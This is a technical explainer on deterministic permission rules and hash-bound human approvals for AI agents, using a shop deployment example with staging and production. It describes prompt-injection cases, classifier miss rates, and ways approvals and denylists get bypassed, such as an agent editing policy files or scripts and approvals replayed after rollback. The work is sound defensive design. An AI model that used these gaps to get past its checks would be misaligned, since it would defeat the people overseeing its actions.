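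A denial doesn't always take precedence, so an owner has to look up the order for each kind of rule. Microsoft lets administrators attach hooks, and a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global denial, though Microsoft's agent logs each override. In Claude Code, Anthropic gives deny rules priority over a hook's "allow", but the sandbox has separate file settings in which permission to read a file overrides a denial. The University of Vermont warns its staff and students about the sandbox settings and tells them that a user can't undo an administrator's deny rule.

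### Allowlists, denylists and argument patterns

An *allowlist* names the calls that may run, and the harness refuses or asks about the rest. A *denylist* names the calls to refuse, and the harness runs the rest. Both will probably have gaps. The user notices a gap in an allowlist at once because it stops useful work, but a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until a harmful call gets through.

An entry that names only a program is often too broad, because the arguments determine what the program does. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shows how to allow one named script:

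- pattern: `python3`
- argPattern: `^safe\.py$`

The first line matches the program that runs Python scripts. The second is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, in which `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end. Together, the two lines allow `python3 safe.py` but not `python3 other.py`. Without `^` and `$`, a longer list of arguments that contained `safe.py` would also match.

This entry can't narrow a broader one. If the list also contains `python3` with no argument pattern, `python3 other.py` matches that entry and runs, so the developer has to remove the broad entry for the narrow one to have any effect. The pattern checks only the script's name, so an agent with permission to edit `safe.py` can change what the entry allows.

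Broad allowlist entries are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% who allow a whole interpreter, such as `python:*`, which it considers essentially equivalent because an interpreter can run any program. Claude Code suspends these broad rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it.

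In Claude Code, a deny or ask rule can match on one parameter of a call, since one bad parameter is enough reason to refuse. An allow rule can't, because one acceptable parameter doesn't show that the rest of the call is safe.

### Progent's policies for each task

A fixed list applies to every task, but the right arguments differ between tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a separate policy for each request, made up of rules about tool names and arguments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-dos in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The to-dos include posting a summary of recent emails to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so later policies allow the agent to read 20 emails and to message that account. One of those emails contains an injected instruction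 to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the email-sending tool, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent then posts the summary.

Progent checks forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that matches neither. Policy P therefore allows the set A(P) of calls that match at least one allow rule and no forbid rule.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, which Shi and colleagues assume is trustworthy. It proposes later changes after seeing tool results, which may contain injected text. Progent therefore checks whether each proposed policy P′ allows any call that the current policy P does not. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If there is no such call, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and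 needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on two benchmarks in which attackers place instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work, the share fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as without Progent.

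These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a user who never reads the requests. That makes the 1.0% harder to achieve, but it also means the solver blocked nothing. The figure therefore reflects how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model that served as both agent and policy writer, wrote policies under attack, with no contribution from monotonic confinement. When the first policy stayed fixed throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting. Human review brought the rate to 0%, assuming the reviewer would spot a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few decisions to make.

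Progent also stopped more attacks and let agents complete more legitimate work than a defence that removed whole tools before the task began. Such a defence has to allow an email tool for every recipient or for none.

The remaining failures show the limits of rules about arguments. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and only rules written by people who knew which tools to trust brought the attack success rate to zero. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks from all their experiments because these only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Booking the wrong hotel can be a permitted call, which Progent would allow.

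### What determinism guarantees

D depends only on the call, the recorded state and the policy, so persuasive text can change the decision only by changing the call or the state. If the stranger's sentence in the deployment log leads the model to propose a different call, the harness checks that call too.

How much a rule in code protects depends on where the harness gets its inputs. In one of Agentao's examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if the argument `confidence` is at least 0.9. The rule is deterministic, but the model supplies the number, so a customer's message that makes the model overconfident also gets the reply sent. *NOMOS* keeps the model from supplying such inputs by recording facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. An agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer therefore has no effect. An outsider might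 still be able to write to a database field that a tool returns, so the owner has to know who controls each recorded fact.

Untrusted text can also make a policy stricter. A harness can record *taint*, a mark showing that untrusted content has influenced a session or a value, and its rules can test for the mark. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two such rules from an earlier system, FIDES. One refuses any consequential call once untrusted content is in the context, and the other stops confidential content from going to a destination without clearance. In the shop, the first rule would block the email the stranger asked for. It would presumably block the staging deployment too, because the agent had to read the log to fix the problem. FORGE, the system *Formal Policy Enforcement* presents, exempts actions that follow from the user's intent and trusted sources.

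Determinism doesn't make a policy correct. *ToolGuardian* (2026) treats its own logical rules as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete. It recommends tests that exercise every rule, scenarios written by independent authors, and *mutation tests*, which deliberately alter a rule to see whether the existing tests fail.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) measured errors in checking code that a language model wrote from a customer-service policy. On held-out airline tasks, the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct calls that would change the database. After the model repaired the code using some of the calls flagged on training tasks, the rate fell to 1.4%. Both versions were equally deterministic, despite their different error rates. Because the repair used only flagged calls, it couldn't reveal violations that the code had missed.

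People make mistakes in policies too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses what seems to be an earlier version of Progent, concludes that its guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete hand-written policies. Simple errors can silently disable a rule. In Claude Code, for example, a rule must use a tool's internal name, and a rule that uses its on-screen label instead may match nothing. Claude Code warns at startup about many deny and ask rules that name no known tool. *NOMOS* checks every rule before it takes effect, to confirm that the tool exists and has the argument the rule tests.

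### Are deterministic boundaries necessary?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no agent can be trustworthy without a check of this kind, citing older failures in computer security. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting all occurred because programs treated data as executable. Each time, the remedy was to change the system's structure. For instance, a database can accept a command and its parameters through separate channels, so there is no need to guess from the text which is which.

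They call an agent secure only if it never executes a forbidden action, even when an attacker chooses its input. They hold that some input can always get past a trained defence, so security in this sense has to come from a mechanism outside the model.

Much of the argument depends on the definition. A developer who could tolerate an occasional unwanted staging deployment doesn't need a guarantee and might reasonably rely on a well-tested model. The argument is much stronger for an action that would be catastrophic even once, especially if attackers can keep trying. Deterministic boundaries seem necessary for a guarantee, but it seems an exaggeration to say that every useful agent needs a guarantee.

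The objection that Bhattarai and Vu take most seriously is that good rules are too hard to write, since no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary action is safe. They reply that the checker only has to enforce rules that people have specified, and that wrongly blocking some calls is an acceptable drawback. They propose targets for limiting this drawback, including fewer than 5% false blocks on representative tasks and less than a 10% fall in task success, but report no measurements. Progent's results suggest that the drawback can be small on benchmark tasks, though an organisation's actual work may be less predictable.

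Their guarantee also assumes *complete mediation*, Anderson's requirement that no action bypass the checker, and a real installation can easily fail to meet it. For example, one version of Progent runs as a proxy and requires no changes to the agent, but it can't control built-in tools that bypass the proxy. A second version, which developers add to the agent's code, can control them.

A shell is a harder case because Bhattarai and Vu require a finite list of action types and explicitly exclude free-form execution. "Run a command" could be on the list, but the command can be an entire program, and the checker would have to work out what it does. The theorem would still be true, but a correct checker might be impossible to write. For a coding agent, their argument works best if the owner confines the shell in a sandbox or replaces it with a few specific tools, such as one that deploys to a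 named target.

The other assumption is that the checker is correctly implemented, and a small detail in a rule can make this false. One of Bhattarai and Vu's sample policies refuses access to confidential files if the most recent input is untrusted, unless the user confirms. Read literally, the rule would stop applying as soon as the user sent another message, even though the untrusted text would still be in the model's context. A taint mark that lasts for the whole session would fix this but lead to more refusals.

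### Hard denies in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode has a control close to deterministic denial. Anthropic designed the classifier model that reviews actions in this mode never to approve certain categories of action, called *hard denies*, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To carry out such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add rules for actions they never want allowed, even at a user's request.

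Each category has a fixed outcome, but the classifier determines which calls belong to it. If a leak is misclassified as an ordinary upload, the hard deny never applies. In tests with synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic says the attacks were built to find failures and that the rate doesn't apply to real traffic. Both percentages are for the classifier as a whole, so the miss rate for hard denies alone could be higher or lower.

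*MetaPermit* (2026) divides the work in a similar way. A language model infers attributes of a call, such as whether its inputs fit the user's request, and a fixed, ordered list of rules turns those attributes into a decision. In one example, a user asks an agent to refund a friend who overpaid for dinner. The rules allow a transfer to the friend's account and refuse one to an account an attacker chose, although both calls use the same tool. A coded pattern could make that distinction only if somebody had entered the friend's account number beforehand. The language model makes the policy more flexible, but it can infer the attributes incorrectly.

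A classifier with no randomness is deterministic in the literal sense, because it gives the same answer to the same input. But if an attacker can write part of that input, a persuasive sentence could still change the answer. A coded rule resists persuasion because it tests only the call and the recorded state. Owners can use both in Claude Code, which applies its deny rules before it consults the classifier. An exact rule against `./deploy.sh production` therefore blocks that command even if the classifier would have approved it.

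### Assumptions that fail, and their repairs

A denylist has to be updated whenever the software gains a feature that belongs on it, and eventually somebody adds a feature and forgets the list. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) records that before version 2026.4.23, an agent with access to OpenClaw's configuration tool could change sensitive settings that nobody had added to a hand-maintained denylist. OpenClaw replaced the list with an allowlist of a few settings for prompts, models and mentions, and now rejects all other changes through that tool. An agent can't use the tool to change a new setting until a developer adds it to the allowlist, which protects sensitive settings but also blocks harmless ones.

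A second assumption is that the checker and the program that executes the call interpret it the same way. They may differ if the checker compares text while the executor follows a link, expands a variable or applies the shell's grammar. Anthropic says that Claude Code's shell rules match the form in which the agent usually writes a command and aren't a security boundary around a program. It also calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments fragile, because the same request can be written in many ways. It recommends the sandbox for file and network limits that don't depend on how the command is written.

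The general fix is to resolve the call once, check the resolved form, and pass exactly that form to the executor. When an owner mounts a host folder in OpenClaw's sandbox, OpenClaw checks the path as written and again after following any links, so a link can't lead to a forbidden folder. For commands, a harness can start a program directly with a list of arguments instead of using the shell, so the checker doesn't have to parse commands the way the shell does.

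The third assumption is that the agent can't change the policy. It fails if the agent may write to the folder that holds the rules, or if a tool that looks harmless can alter the harness's settings. It also failed in the OpenClaw flaw, where the exposed settings included the operator's policy controls and the changes could survive a restart. The fix is to store the policy where none of the agent's tools can write and accept changes only from an authenticated person. Anything that can override the policy needs the same protection, including the hooks in Microsoft's agent, which only administrators may create. If the policy must change during a task, a comparison like Progent's can let the agent's side remove permissions while a person decides on additions.

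### Allowing staging and denying production

The developer could write the following policy for the shop. Denials override permissions, and the harness resolves every path before it checks the rules.

| Tool | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | The program is `/work/shop/deploy.sh` and any argument is `production` | Deny |
| Shell | The program is `/work/shop/deploy.sh`, the working directory is `/work/shop`, and the only argument is `staging` | Allow |
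| Read | The path is inside `/work/shop` | Allow |
| Write | The path is `/work/shop/staging.conf`, the file with the wrong setting | Allow |
| Any | No other row matches | Deny |

When the agent proposes `./deploy.sh staging` in `/work/shop`, only the second row matches, and the command runs. A production deployment matches the first row, and the harness refuses it. If the model writes `./deploy.sh prod`, no specific row matches and the harness refuses the call by default, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the script accepts abbreviations.

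Even without the first row, the default would refuse production deploys. The row keeps them blocked if a colleague later gets tired of refusals and adds a rule that allows `./deploy.sh *`, because a deny rule overrides an allow rule.

In Claude Code, the developer could approximate the shell rules by denying `Bash(./deploy.sh production *)` and allowing `Bash(./deploy.sh staging)`. The deny rule also covers `./deploy.sh production` on its own, because a space and star at the end of a rule also match the command with nothing after it. Since these rules match the command's text rather than the program it resolves to, the developer should also choose the dontAsk mode, which would most likely refuse the production command if it were written differently.

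The policy doesn't let the agent edit `deploy.sh`, because an edited script could publish to production when it receives the word `staging`. The write permission for `staging.conf` may leave a similar gap. If that file contains the staging server's address, the agent could change the address to the production server's, and the second row would still allow the deployment. The developer could move the address to a file the agent can't write. Keeping the production login out of the session is more reliable, because the production server would then refuse the deployment even if the rules have another gap.

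## Approvals tied to one exact request

The shop's policy allows `./deploy.sh staging` and refuses production, but the harness can't determine from those rules whether the developer wants a staging deployment this afternoon, while a colleague is testing there. The developer could change the staging row's outcome from allow to ask, so the harness holds each staging deployment until someone answers. The scope of a "yes" then depends on what the harness ties it to.

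### From a whole session to one exact run

The table orders approvals from broad to narrow and assumes that no deny rule intervenes.

| The approval covers | What it would let through in the shop |
|---|---|
| The session | Any call to any tool, including a production deployment and an email containing the configuration file |
| One tool, the shell | Any shell command, including `./deploy.sh production` |
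| A command pattern, `./deploy.sh *` | A deployment to staging or production |
| One exact command, `./deploy.sh staging` | Whatever script has that name in whatever folder the command runs |
| The exact command with its context and files | The current script, run with the argument `staging` in `/work/shop` and in the same environment |

Broad approvals go wrong when the agent's next call differs from the one the person had in mind. *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) points out that consent to a session or a class of tools isn't tied to specific arguments, so consent given for a search may also permit a transfer of money. Like the allowlist entry for `safe.py`, the approval in the fourth row isn't tied to the script's contents, even though it looks narrow.

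When OpenClaw asks about a command, the owner can answer "allow once", "allow always" or "deny". "Allow once" covers only that command. "Allow always" saves a standing permission, which spares the owner later prompts and so affects how much attention they have left for the others. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (*Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026) read OpenClaw's released code and found that it matches saved permissions against a command's arguments and working directory. If it checks nothing else, a saved permission to run `deploy.sh` would still match after the script was edited.

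### Canonical form and hashing

To tie an approval to one request, the harness has to recognise that request later. Comparing the model's raw text would be unreliable, because the same request can list its fields in any order and with any spacing. The harness therefore puts the request into *canonical form*, a single agreed way of writing it. For JSON, a common text format for structured data, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) sorts the fields, removes optional spaces and sets a single format for numbers.

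Some tool-call formats carry the arguments as JSON text inside the larger request. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) requires the harness to parse that text before putting it into canonical form. Otherwise, the same payment written in two ways could get two separate approvals, both usable.

A canonical form that is too fine treats equal requests as different. Kodathala and colleagues found an example in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers in Python's style instead of JCS's. Three of the five numbers they tried would have come out differently in a checker written in another language. The checker would then refuse a valid approval, which is annoying but safe.

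A form that is too coarse is dangerous because it gives two different requests the same text. If a harness joined a command's arguments with spaces, a command to delete the one file `old site` would look the same as a command to delete the two files `old` and `site`. OpenClaw joins arguments with spaces when it tests patterns people write by hand, but the entries it saves after an approval can use a separator that keeps the arguments apart. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway also records each argument's type. It leaves out the agent's explanation of its actions because the explanation doesn't affect what runs.

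The harness then applies a *cryptographic hash function* such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. The same input always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces an unrelated one. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, although they could exist in principle. A harness can therefore store a script's fingerprint as 64 hexadecimal characters and use it to detect any later edit.

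Hashing also lets a harness record the environment, which often contains passwords, without copying the passwords into the approval record. Someone could still guess a short secret and check the guess against the hash. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) therefore lets implementers mix random data into sensitive values, such as an account number, before hashing them.

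### The binding formula

Let c be the command as a list of arguments, d the working directory, e the environment, and f₁ to fₙ the contents of the files that the harness binds. With C for the canonical form and H for the hash function, the binding is

B = H(C(c, d, H(e), H(f₁), …, H(fₙ)))

The harness computes B when it prepares the request for approval, and stores the result as B₀. Immediately before execution it reads every item again and computes B₁. It runs the command only if

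B₁ = B₀

If C never gives two different requests the same form and H never gives two different inputs the same hash, the hashes match only when every bound item is unchanged. As with a deny rule, the model does not decide the result.

Each item is in the formula because what the command does depends on it. `./deploy.sh` refers to the script of that name in the current folder, so in a folder with last month's copy of the shop, the same command would publish last month's site. The environment includes PATH, the list of folders where the shell looks for programs. If the script calls a program by name, a changed PATH can make it run a different one. The hashes cover only the items in the formula, so a script that reads a file outside the formula can have a different effect even when the hashes match.

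One combined hash shows that something changed but not what. To tell the developer that the script changed, the harness also has to keep the separate hashes or the full plan. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* recommends that a blocked action return the reason, the state the harness observed, and a new request that the harness has prepared but not executed.

### Expiry, single use and the approver

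The lecture's approval record holds the hash, the approver's identity, the time of issue, an expiry time and a *nonce* (a random value the system accepts only once), because a matching hash alone doesn't show that the right person agreed to the command or that anybody still wants it to run. Before running the command, the code checks that the approval hasn't expired, the hash matches and the nonce is unused.

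Expiry prevents a stale approval from being used. The developer might approve the deployment at 2 p.m., and the agent might get stuck on another step until 9 p.m. By then, the colleague could be halfway through a test, even though the command and files are unchanged. Approvals in the lecture last 15 minutes, as does the sample in Schrock's proposal. Das's sample lasts nine seconds, which is practical because software issues it just before the call and no person has to answer in that time.

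If each approval works only once, an agent can't use one "yes" to deploy every few minutes until the approval expires. The harness has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two copies of the request could both pass the check before the approval is marked. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mark the approval as used before the first change to the outside world, and it stays used if the program then crashes. The developer may have to approve again, but restarting the program can't repeat the deployment. Das applies the same principle to a call that times out after its approval has been used. The harness may look up the original result or make a new request, but it may not run the call again.

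The record of used approvals must be stored where a restart can't undo it. Kodathala and colleagues found that in five agent frameworks, restoring an earlier saved state of a run also reset the approval to unused, and the approved call ran a second time. Keeping the record outside the saved state would fix this.

Checking the approver's identity prevents the agent, or a stranger steering it, from answering the agent's own approval request. According to OpenClaw, sending a request to a group chat doesn't entitle everyone there to approve it. On Telegram, for instance, the whole group may see the prompt, but only accounts on the approver list can answer it, and an answer with an invented request number approves nothing. OpenClaw also keeps the right to approve separate from ordinary write permission and advises owners to treat it as seriously as the right to run commands remotely.

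Schrock forbids whoever initiates an action from approving it and lets a policy require several approvers. In his design, approvers sign with their own cryptographic keys, so the company running the approval service can't forge an approval. But a signature proves only that an enrolled key signed the request, and the organisation's directory has to establish whose key it is.

### OpenClaw's exec approvals

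OpenClaw's shell tool, "exec", can run commands on the machine that hosts OpenClaw's central process, the *gateway*, or on another connected machine, a *node*. When a command for a node needs approval, OpenClaw first prepares one canonical plan, which contains the exact arguments, the working directory, the executable's path if applicable, and any environment settings. For a script, OpenClaw also tries to snapshot the file. It stores the plan in the approval record and sends the request to the owner's approval apps.

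The shell tool returns an approval number at once, so the agent can do other work until the answer arrives. If several devices show the request, the first answer counts. If nobody answers within the default limit of 30 minutes, OpenClaw denies the command and tells the agent that the command did not run.

After approval, the gateway forwards the stored plan instead of asking the agent for the command again. If the caller has meanwhile changed the command, the folder, the agent or the session, the gateway rejects the run as a mismatch. Reusing the plan prevents later edits to the request from changing the command that runs. Someone may still edit the files on disk during those 30 minutes, so OpenClaw has to check them again before it starts the command.

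OpenClaw refuses to run some commands even if a person would approve them. For a command that runs code through an interpreter, it must identify exactly one local file to bind the approval to. It can do this for `./deploy.sh staging` but not for `npm run deploy`, which looks up a command in the project's settings and may run several files. OpenClaw therefore denies an approval-based run of that command "instead of claiming semantic coverage it does not have". It suggests using a sandbox, a separate machine, or an allowlist entry whose breadth the owner accepts instead. The allowlist entry may be the easiest option, but it gives up the binding altogether.

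The reviewer model in OpenClaw's automatic mode has tighter limits than a person. It may approve a command only if OpenClaw can bind every program in the chain that launches it. A command such as `bash -lc 'printf ok'` goes to a person, because `bash` started that way also reads startup files that OpenClaw has not bound.

By default, OpenClaw denies a command when it can't reach an approver. The owner can change this fallback to allow allowlisted commands or all commands, but OpenClaw always denies the strict cases, such as code written directly into the command line, if nobody can answer. Owners of older installations should check the setting, because OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation gave the fallback as "deny" in one place and listed "full", meaning allow, among the default settings in another. By June the documentation gave the default as "deny" throughout. None of this applies if the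 owner has kept the no-prompt default.

### One bound file or several

According to its June 2026 documentation, OpenClaw tries to bind a script's approval to one local file and denies the run if that file changes after approval. This binding is "best-effort" because an interpreter can load code in ways that OpenClaw doesn't model.

The September 2026 account seems broader. According to OpenClaw, an approval is tied to the canonical command, the working directory, a hash of the environment and "content-hashed file operands", meaning the files named in the command. The account adds execution plans for supported pipelines and command chains. If the agent proposes `./test.sh && ./deploy.sh staging`, which deploys only if the tests pass, such a plan should limit OpenClaw to the commands the developer approved.

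The difference is partly real progress and probably partly wording. OpenClaw's more detailed guide to approvals still describes the binding of a script to one local file as best-effort. The guide also describes how OpenClaw, on the gateway, records every program that a command will launch before anyone reviews the request, then checks them all again before running the command. For a program that can be overwritten, it compares the contents as well as the location. If someone has put a different program earlier on PATH, OpenClaw denies the run.

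Commands on a node get less protection while they wait for approval. The approval record for a node covers the main program and one script, but not every program inside a shell wrapper. For those inner programs, the check begins only when the approved command reaches the node, so it can't detect a replacement made while the developer was deciding. Storing the programs where the agent can't write would prevent most of these replacements. An owner who depends on the binding should plan for only one protected script file per command, and can test an installation by editing a second file between the approval and the run.

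### `deploy.sh` changes during the wait

At 14:00 the agent proposes `./deploy.sh staging`, and the harness prepares the request and hashes the script. The developer is in a meeting. At 14:08 the colleague downloads the latest changes from the repository, which include a new `deploy.sh` that empties the staging database before it publishes the site. At 14:12 the developer, who remembers the old script, approves the request.

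| Bound item | At the request, 14:00 | Before launch, 14:12 | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | `./deploy.sh staging` | `./deploy.sh staging` | Yes |
| Working directory | `/work/shop` | `/work/shop` | Yes |
| Hash of the environment | E | E | Yes |
| Hash of `deploy.sh` | S₁ | S₂ | No |

Since S₁ and S₂ differ, B₁ differs from B₀, and the harness denies the run. The colleague's test data survives.

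If the approval had covered only the command's text, the check would have compared only the first row, found a match and let the command empty the database. Hashing the text or comparing the folder wouldn't have helped, because the text was identical both times and the change was inside a file that the text only refers to by name.

The harness should also take the first hash before the developer reviews the script. If it had first hashed the script when the developer pressed the button at 14:12, it would have recorded the new version and found no drift, even though the developer had never seen that version. OpenClaw avoids this by preparing the plan and its bindings before the review.

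The harness would also have denied the run if the colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, because it doesn't distinguish harmless edits from harmful ones. The developer then has to answer a second request, which ideally shows what changed in the script. In a busy repository these repeat requests are a nuisance, but a team could reduce them by deploying from a separate copy that nobody edits. Missing a harmful change is more serious. If the new instruction had been in a settings file that `deploy.sh` reads, a harness that ties approval only to the script would have allowed the run.

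### Between the last check and the run

Security researchers call the underlying problem *time of check to time of use*. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program uses it as if the check still held. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how this happens in agents, which mix reasoning with tool calls and have no standard way to make a check and an action one indivisible step. Human approval widens the gap between check and action from a fraction of a second to minutes or hours.

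Recomputing the hash just before launch closes most of the gap. In the shop, the script could still change between the final hash and the shell's reading of it. The harness can prevent this by running a private copy of the exact contents it hashed, stored where neither the agent nor the colleague can write.

When an agent's action changes another system, that system can make the last check itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested this with LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, on tasks that edit support tickets. In one test, the framework without added checks applied all 14 writes, including eight that lacked valid authority. With checks added, the framework stopped some attempts before the tool ran, and the ticket system stopped others, including one whose approver had withdrawn after the first check. The model had no turn between that withdrawal and the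 attempted write, so a more careful model couldn't have caught the problem.

A larger test had five models attempt 131 writes, with a script playing the approvers and ticket owners. The system applied all 62 writes that had a current approval for that exact change and refused the other 69. This is good evidence that the check works as specified, at least on five simple ticket tasks. Because the approvers were scripted, the test can't show whether the approvals were sensible.

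### How well agent frameworks bind approvals

Many developers build agents with a framework and use whatever approval feature it has. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such runtimes, running test programs against nine and reading the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They could measure whether approval was tied to the call's exact arguments in eight of the approval features they ran. Three tied approval to those arguments, one did so partly, and four let the call change after approval.

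A feature passed only if it resisted both a party that could resume the paused run and one that could edit the run's saved state. OpenAI's Agents SDK passed because it ties each call to one canonical set of arguments and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Google's ADK resisted the first party but not the second. LangGraph and Agno run whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes, and the approver's answer is only "approve", which isn't tied to specific arguments. Pydantic AI takes the arguments from a message history that the caller supplies, and in CrewAI a later script can alter what an earlier one approved. In each of these, the developer could mistakenly believe that a person had approved the exact call.

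These results describe the frameworks' documented approval features, and a careful team can add the missing checks. The researchers also built a gateway as a reference design, which gives them a stake in the comparison, though they have published their code. They didn't test the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. They judged OpenClaw's support for binding and single use to be partial, but left this out of the counts because they hadn't run OpenClaw.

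In nearly all of these frameworks, the function that asks for approval usually runs in the same process as the agent, so an attacker who controls that process can also supply the approval. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval is an independent safeguard only if a compromised agent can't produce it. Even a perfect hash doesn't help if the agent can write the approval record.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

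European payment law has required a similar binding for years. Customers confirm online payments with an authentication code, and a thief who obtained a code that worked for any payment could use it for a different one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires *dynamic linking*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. A provider may accept each code only once. If a customer confirms a payment of 50 euros to an electrician, the code can't be used to pay the electrician 500 euros or to pay anyone else.

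The regulation requires this property but lets providers choose the technique. One of its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible solutions. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code.

Kodathala and colleagues model their approach to agents on this rule, but extend it from two fields to the complete call. The extension is necessary because the amount and payee cover most of what matters about a payment, while a shell command has no equivalent pair. The word `staging` resembles a payee, but the script determines where the site goes.

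The payment rule also requires providers to protect what the payer sees, from the moment the code is generated until it is used. An agent's harness should likewise display the same canonical request that it hashes. If it showed the agent's own summary instead, the person's approval would be tied to a request they never saw.

The rule is looser for payments sent in a batch, where the code must be specific to the total and to the list of payees. That wording apparently doesn't require the code to fix how much each payee receives. A harness that requests approval for several calls at once can easily be stricter by hashing the full list of calls.

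### Internet-Drafts on binding tool calls

The proposals by Das and Schrock are *Internet-Drafts*, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. All are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and the IETF does not endorse. A draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it, and it can change at any time. Das issued a new revision of *tool_use Is Not invoke()* on 5 September 2026, about a week after the previous one. Both authors also have a stake in their proposals. Schrock's company develops the protocol that his draft defines, and Das lists pending patent applications on some of the concepts. The drafts are useful as detailed designs, but they don't show that anyone has adopted them.

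Das focuses on the component that carries out the call. Just before the call, this component hashes the live arguments again and compares the result with the approved hash. It also checks the tool, the destination, the expiry time and whether the approval has been used. An approval for a refund of 12.00 therefore can't authorize one of 1,200.00. Human approval is one input to the earlier decision and never replaces this last check.

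Models often propose several calls in one message, and Das requires a separate authorization for each. If the shop's agent proposes to read a log and deploy to staging, approving the log read does not approve the deployment. The harness must also wait until the model has finished writing a call before checking it, because part of a command can mean something different from the whole.

Schrock is more concerned with proving the approval afterward. The approver signs the action's hash together with the policy, the intended recipient system, a nonce and an expiry time. An auditor can later verify the signature without contacting the company that ran the approval service. In *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, Schrock (2026) observes that many new formats for logging agents' actions reserve a field for human authorization without defining what belongs there.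 He proposes filling it with a hash that points to this kind of signed approval.

Schrock treats a signed receipt as evidence of an approval, but another system still has to decide whether the action may proceed. A receipt can't prove that the approver understood the request or that nobody used the same approval elsewhere. Only the executing system's own live record can prevent such reuse.

The shell is as much a problem for Das as it was for Bhattarai and Vu. He treats any argument that is itself a program for the tool to interpret as a failure to meet his specification, and most shell calls pass such an argument, including `./deploy.sh staging`.

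## When the approved request has a different effect

Suppose the developer approves `./deploy.sh staging`, nobody edits the script, and every hash matches at launch. The staging site can still differ from the one the developer expected, because the hashes cover only the recorded inputs, not the command's effect.

Let x be the bound inputs and w everything else that influences the outcome, such as the contents of a database. The effect depends on both:

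effect = E(x, w)

The harness confirms that x is the same at launch as at the request. If w has changed from w₀ to w₁ in the meantime, the developer approved E(x, w₀) but gets E(x, w₁). The two effects are certain to match only if the binding includes everything that determines the effect, leaving nothing in w to change. Few real commands meet that condition, and the best fix depends on what the binding leaves out.

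### A script that fetches the newest image

Suppose `deploy.sh` downloads the container *image* (a packaged copy of the shop's software) labelled `latest` and starts it on the staging server. The team's build system moves that label to each new build. The harness will detect an edit to the script, a different argument or a different folder, but not a build that a colleague publishes while the developer is deciding, because the script still refers to `latest`.

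Pinning the version fixes this. Image registries identify each image by a hash of its contents as well as by a label. If the script refers to the image by that hash, the script's own hash covers the image too. Every release then requires a script edit and a new approval, but the developer presumably wanted to approve the choice of release. Alternatively, the harness could look up `latest` when it prepares the request, show the developer the image's hash, and pass that hash to the script as an argument.

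Scripts also depend on other files in the repository. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often those files change while the approved one stays the same. In each of 20 public repositories, he chose one file that somebody might approve and listed every repository file that the resulting run is configured to read. In the repositories' histories, 542 commits (saved changes) altered at least one listed file, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All were ordinary development changes. In one demonstration, a one-line edit to a settings file reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved file alone still passed.

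Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file relies on other files, so 54.6% isn't an estimate for repositories in general. Within the sample, the share ranged from 1 of 24 to 145 of 184, depending on how the approved file used the others.

For a single deployment, he recommends running the exact commit the person approved. The approval then covers every file in the repository, but any later commit ends it, so it doesn't suit a standing permission. Binding the approval to only the files that the run reads would have required a new approval for about one commit in ten.

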